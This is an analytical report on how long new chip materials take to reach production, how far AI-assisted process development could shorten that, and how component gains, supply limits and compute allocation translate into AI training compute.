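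A chip factory can take more than a year to reach volume production after its building is finished. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that construction of its second Arizona factory was complete by April 2026, but volume production will not begin until the second half of 2027. Wei said in April that TSMC was trying hard to get equipment sooner. By July, the company saw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, because it arranges capacity with toolmakers well in advance. Arranging capacity early is harder when the toolmaker still has to invent the machine.

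The Japanese company Rapidus is trying to go faster. It broke ground on its first factory in September 2023, received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine 15 months later and took another four months to print a test pattern with it, according to Converge Digest (2025). In July 2025, it had working two-nanometre transistors 12 days after starting its first wafers. It plans mass production for 2027, so turning a working transistor into a product would take about as long as building the factory did. Rapidus had a head start, since more than 150 of its engineers had learned the process from IBM in the United States.

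The time needed to process a wafer also limits development, because many tests have to happen one after another. At 120 days per wafer, engineers can complete only three full rounds a year. Rapidus promises 50 days, which would allow seven, and 15 days for urgent wafers, which would allow 24. Engineers already save some time by running test wafers through only a few steps, but a fault caused by an interaction between steps far apart in the process may appear only on a complete wafer.

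### People first, algorithms last

Process engineers spend much of their time searching for recipes, the machine settings for a single step. In a contest at Lam Research, Kanarik and colleagues halved the cost of such a search and measured where people and algorithms each did best.

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silica. Players could change 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flow and temperature, and the hole had to meet six targets, including its width at different depths. A simulator calculated the results. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch, based on real laboratory costs. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

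Six engineers with doctorates took part, three of them with over seven years' experience. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The researchers then tried three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from past results and uses it to choose the next test. Starting from random recipes, the algorithms beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. The researchers let one unsuccessful attempt continue to the end, which cost $739,000.

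The algorithms did much better when they took over from the expert partway. The expert supplied early results and a narrower range for each setting, and the best algorithm then finished the job for a typical total of $52,000. If the expert stopped too early, the algorithm wasted tests on hopeless recipes, but an expert who continued too long spent the company's money on small improvements that the algorithm could have found more cheaply. Engineers almost always changed one or two settings at a time, which works less well near the end, when fixing one measurement tends to spoil another.

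A cheaper method may take longer. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, while the engineers averaged four. For $20,000, an algorithm could test ten recipes in ten batches, and an engineer could test 16 recipes in four batches. If each batch took a week, the cheaper method could finish later. Algorithms can also choose several recipes at once, but they did not do so in this experiment.

The contest covered one simulated step out of hundreds, and the algorithms started with no information about plasma chemistry. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the subject and might supply some of the expert's early guidance. The 2023 result is therefore better evidence that prior knowledge matters than that it must come from people.

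### AI in today's factories

Recent work uses deep learning in etching for more than choosing recipes. *EPreNet* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts the shape an etch will leave, and it also reviews other uses. Some models detect when a machine starts to drift, and others predict faults in a pattern before anyone makes it. In one earlier study, a network predicted, with an average error below 15%, how far etched patterns would differ from the design. That is accurate enough to help discard bad ideas, but a production recipe needs much tighter control.

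Rapidus has the most ambitious plan. Chip factories usually process many wafers together in some steps, so engineers learn only how the batch turned out. Rapidus processes every wafer separately and feeds the data into AI models, which it expects will improve yields faster. It hopes to reach a commercial yield in three to six months instead of a year, but Tom's Hardware reports that it has not published a yield figure. However, Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some machines handle fewer wafers this way, which could make chips more expensive and even lengthen production.

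Chipmakers keep their yield data secret, so AI may already help more than published results suggest. But no public evidence yet shows that AI has shortened the complete route from a new material to a product.

### How much time could better AI save?

Accurate simulation could save the most. In the Lam contest, each virtual etch took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. With a 0.003% chance of success per recipe, a random search would need to try about 33,000 recipes. A thousand 16-core computers could simulate them all in under six hours, while testing them on real wafers would cost at least $33 million. If simulations matched real results, AI could develop many process steps almost as fast as it could propose them.

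Simulators do not yet match real machines closely enough. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted theirs to reproduce real trends rather than exact measurements, so a recipe that succeeded in the simulator would still need work on a real machine. They also argue that AI will keep running short of data near the target, where many settings interact and each new measurement costs over $1,000. A better physics model would reduce this need for data, but someone would first have to check it on the new material.

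Parallel trials and fewer mistakes would speed up development even without perfect simulators. Intel might have saved most of its first two years if it had tried atomic layer deposition alongside the other methods. An AI that knew the literature well might have suspected the silicon gate earlier. Most of hafnium's 11 years went into problems like these, so better thinking could have saved a lot of time. Construction probably added little delay, because Intel built a new factory in Arizona while still developing the process.

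We can make a rough estimate by starting from the hafnium timeline and keeping the physical steps. We assume that AI plans every round of tests very well, laboratories can run many wafers at once, and suitable machines and precursors already exist.

| Stage | Hafnium | With much better AI | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a material and build a good transistor | 7 years | 14 months | Ten rounds of test devices, six weeks each |
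| Fit it into the full process | 1.5 years | 8 months | Five rounds of complete wafers, 50 days each |
| Make working processors and test their ageing | 2 years | 10 months | Five more rounds, then a six-week test |
| Start volume production | 10 months | 10 months | No change |
| Total | About 11 years | 3.5 years | |

The result depends heavily on the numbers of rounds, which are guesses. It also depends on Rapidus's promised wafer time, and at today's typical 120 days the total rises to almost five and a half years. If the company has to build a new factory and waits until development is finished, the total rises to between six and eight years. A chipmaker could save some of that time by starting construction early, as Intel did, but it would be risking billions of dollars on a material that might still fail its ageing tests.

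Robots could shorten the early rounds, and better simulators could remove some of them, so three and a half years is not a hard minimum. To get below two years, however, complete wafers would have to pass through the factory in weeks, and engineers would have to trust a new material after very few wafers.

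## How component gains change training compute

Once a better wire, optical link or circuit is in production chips, its effect on AI training depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilization for 100 days. The run performs about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising the number of chips, their rated speed, their utilization or the length of the run by 10% would raise the total by 10%.

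### Where recent growth came from

Epoch AI estimated how fast each quantity has grown for the largest AI models since 2018:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Share of the growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| Utilization | About 1.1-fold | Not included |

Total training compute grew 4.17-fold a year. Growth rates multiply, so Epoch AI calculated each component's share of that growth from the logarithms of the rates. It left out utilization because it had figures for only 22 models.

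Faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth in training compute. If AI had packed two years of chip improvement into each year and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown about 5.9-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

Newer figures give a similar split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods. Bigger budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth and better chip performance per dollar for the rest.

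The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while their computing power rose about 17-fold. More electricity accounts for a factor of 9.5. The remaining factor of about 1.8, roughly a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

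Training time cannot keep growing at the old rate. At 1.53-fold a year, a three-month run would become an 11-month run within three years. Long runs also have a disadvantage, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and a bigger budget. In a simple model, the run must end on a fixed date and can use only the computing power the developer could afford at the start. If that computing power grows at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1/*g*. With Epoch AI's rates for budgets and performance per dollar, the best length is about seven months. If performance per dollar doubled every year, it would be about six months, so faster hardware progress would slightly favour shorter runs. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips instead.

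### How fast chips improve per dollar and per watt

The 49% figure comes from 12 quarters of sales data. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation, and fitted a growth curve to the results. The plausible range is 36% to 66% a year. The calculation multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score.

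The performance per dollar of AI chips rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A short trend that ends just after such a jump may overstate the long-term pace. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

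The usual estimate that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year may also be slightly high. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020), a gain of 32% a year. Performance per dollar and per watt have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of new chips draws roughly as much power as a dollar's worth of old ones. A developer that triples its spending on chips therefore needs about three times as much electricity, even though each new chip is more efficient.

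### What a gain in one component is worth

Most new materials and optical devices improve only one part of a computer. Suppose that part uses a share *f* of a site's power, and an improvement lets it do the same work with *k* times less energy. The other parts still use 1 − *f*, and the improved part now uses *f*/*k*. If the site's power supply is fixed, the amount of computing it can do rises by a factor of:

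1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and usually apply it to time instead of energy.

For example, if networking uses 10% of a site's power and becomes 3.5 times as efficient, power use falls to 0.9 + 0.1/3.5, or about 0.929 of the original, so the site can do 7.7% more computing with the same power. If matrix arithmetic uses 40% of the power and a perfect photonic processor does it using no power, the other 60% remains, so the site can do 1.67 times as much computing.

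Published estimates imply a smaller networking gain. Patel and colleagues estimate that networking uses 9% of a large Blackwell cluster's power, which is close to the illustrative figure. But the 3.5-fold saving that Nvidia promised applies to the optical transceivers, which use only about 4%. The 40% for matrix arithmetic is a round number, and real photonic processors would also use energy to convert signals, so the table includes a threefold improvement as well.

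| Improvement | Share of power (*f*) | Efficiency gain (*k*) | Extra computing for the same power | Time to grow as much at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (illustrative) | 10% | 3.5 | 7.7% | 17 days |
| Optical transceivers | 4% | 3.5 | 2.9% | 7 days |
| Matrix arithmetic (illustrative) | 40% | 3 | 36% | 2.3 months |
| Free matrix arithmetic (illustrative) | 40% | Unlimited | 67% | 3.8 months |

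The last column shows how long training compute would take to grow by the same amount on its recent trend. Even hardware that did matrix arithmetic for free, which nobody can build, would put developers less than four months ahead of that trend.

When money is the limit, *f* is a share of cost. In 2025, buyers spent about $196 billion on the AI chips in Epoch AI's price data. The four leading American designers spent $52 billion on components, according to Epoch AI. The two figures cover slightly different chips, but components appear to make up about a quarter of the price, and memory about a sixth. Halving the cost of memory would then let buyers afford 9% more chips if manufacturers passed on the whole saving, which they would have little reason to do during a shortage.

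### Why a loop needs repeated gains

A component gain raises the level of training compute once. If it lets a site do 7.7% more computing this year, the site can still do 7.7% more next year than it could have without the gain, but the growth rate returns to what it was. A hardware loop needs new gains to keep arriving at an increasing rate.

Repeating the same improvement adds less computing each time. After the 3.5-fold improvement, the network in the example uses only 3% of the site's power. A second 3.5-fold improvement would add just 2.2% to the computing, and a third would add 0.6%. Even a network that used no energy would add only 11% to the original computing. AI would have to improve memory, processors, cooling and power supply as well as links, because whichever part improves least ends up using most of the power.

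The time between gains matters as much as their size. A 67% gain every 11 years, the time hafnium took, would add about 5% a year. The same gain every three and a half years, the optimistic estimate for AI-assisted development, would add 16% a year.

Some of that would not add to the existing trend, because the 49% annual rise in performance per dollar already comes from many component gains, including better memory, denser transistors and new number formats. A material that arrives when the next improvement was due keeps the trend going, as hafnium did. AI speeds up hardware progress only if it finds improvements that engineers would have missed, or finds them sooner than engineers would have.

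### How new chips enter the installed stock

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with as much computing power as about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because data centres take three to six months to start using new chips.

A new generation of chips can take over sales quickly. In Epoch AI's price data, Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. The installed stock changes more slowly because older chips keep running. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

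How quickly a better chip raises total computing power depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. Suppose a new chip offers 20% more FLOP/s per dollar and takes half of all spending in its first year and all of it in the second. The stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, total computing power would be about 7% higher after one year and 16% higher after two than it would be without the new chip. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, the gains would be 2% and 6%. The current building boom therefore helps new hardware spread unusually fast, and a slowdown in spending would delay the benefit of any discovery.

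A developer can fill a new site with the latest chips and get the full 20% gain for a training run when the site opens, without waiting for the whole stock to change. Epoch AI found in June that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a developer has to plan its power and cooling before knowing exactly which chips will be available.

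### Competition from inference and experiments

A developer can also use extra computing power to serve customers or test ideas. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of its R&D computing power went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its products. Suppose a developer uses half of its computing power for R&D, and a quarter of that half for final training runs. If it keeps the same proportions, only an eighth of any extra computing power will go to final runs.

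Better chips may not leave more compute for training, because demand for inference appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the number of tokens the world's chips can produce rises three- to fourfold a year, while demand rises about tenfold. The demand estimate is rough, but it is consistent with rising prices. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, report increases even for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points to the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use but total spending on it rises because people use so much more of it.

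Some hardware gains help inference more than training. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure reflects memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. When chips spend most of their time waiting for data, better memory and links can help much more than the power formula suggests. If an inference chip such as Jalapeño frees GPUs, those GPUs may serve more customers instead of training models.

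### What limits supply in late 2026

The supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as its scarcest input, and that input has changed. In late 2024 and early 2025, it was advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that over all of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. TSMC has since added packaging capacity. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

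Memory then became the tightest limit. Micron has sold all the high-bandwidth memory it can make in 2026, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them.

Foundry capacity is also getting tighter. AI companies once used so few advanced wafers that they could get more by outbidding phone makers. That becomes harder as Rubin and other AI chips move to TSMC's three-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues already described a shortage of three-nanometre wafers in March.

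Power and money limit how many chips buyers can use. Electricity demand rises roughly in line with spending, and many new sites need grid connections or their own generators. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow or raise money from investors, but not at an ever faster rate.

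None of this has stopped growth. The total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and each was on average about 20% more powerful, so the increase in the number of chips again contributed more than the improvement in each chip.

Memory is probably still the tightest limit, with three-nanometre wafers and powered sites close behind. New materials and optical links would help with some limits much more than others:

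| Limit | What could relax it |
|---|---|
| Memory | A less leaky insulator could fit more data on each wafer, but only after years of development. Optical links do not add memory chips. |
| Foundry capacity | Smaller circuits yield more chips per wafer and can use an existing process. New wires or channels usually have to wait for a new process. |
| Packaging | Glass could replace some of today's materials. Co-packaged optics adds packaging work. |
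| Power | Co-packaged optics saves a few percent now. Better wires, transistors and memory could save more later. |
| Money | Any cheaper component helps if its maker lowers the price. |

The limits on power and memory interact, because a site that saves 3% of its power with optical links can use that power only if it can get more accelerators, each of which needs scarce memory. A new memory material would probably come too late to ease the current shortage. Even on the optimistic estimate of three and a half years, a material discovered today would not reach production until 2030, though it might prevent a later shortage.

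Hardware gains could become more valuable once leading developers can no longer grow by renting a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by increasing their share. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry, and investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. A chip that did twice as much per dollar would then replace a year of that growth in investment.

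### What Anthropic's figures imply for faster hardware

The link between training compute and better AI may be weaker than the fivefold trend suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in the capabilities of its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had usually been too high. Even so, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

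The figure covers both reinforcement learning and the first stage of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more.

By the standards of 2026, 10²⁶ FLOP is a small amount of compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with sixteen-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization these chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. Anthropic's chips are too scattered to use for one run, but the comparison shows that final training runs need only a small part of its capacity. Its spending has also grown far beyond what such runs would require. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts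 the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Kaplan's account also casts doubt on the fivefold trend as a guide to current models. GPT-4 used about 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023. Three years of fivefold annual growth would have brought leading models to about 10²⁷, over ten times the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. Epoch AI acknowledges it has little data on closed models released after early 2025. If training compute is now only doubling each year, a 7.7% gain in hardware equals 39 days of growth instead of 17, and free matrix arithmetic equals almost nine months. Slower growth makes each hardware gain look bigger in this comparison, but it also suggests developers have found other ways to improve their models.

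Faster chips probably make only a small direct contribution to AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of that progress, which leaves 20% to 40% for larger training runs and better data. If better chips supply a quarter of the growth in training compute, they contribute at most 5% to 10% of AI progress through larger runs.

Faster chips also contribute indirectly, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Developers need to test a new training method in experiments, often at several model sizes, before they risk a major run on it. Faster chips let researchers test more ideas in the same time, and let AI agents do more of the research. This fits Kaplan's view that computing power can be a vital research resource even when final runs are small. A chip that is good at inference or medium-sized experiments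 could therefore do more for AI progress than one that is good only at very large runs.

Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a model design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher could easily dismiss the design after a small test. Part of the progress credited to algorithms would then be impossible without more hardware. Davidson thinks the effect is small over the few months between a company's measurements, but it could matter more over the years that a hardware loop would take.

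Algorithms can still improve quickly without new chips. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.
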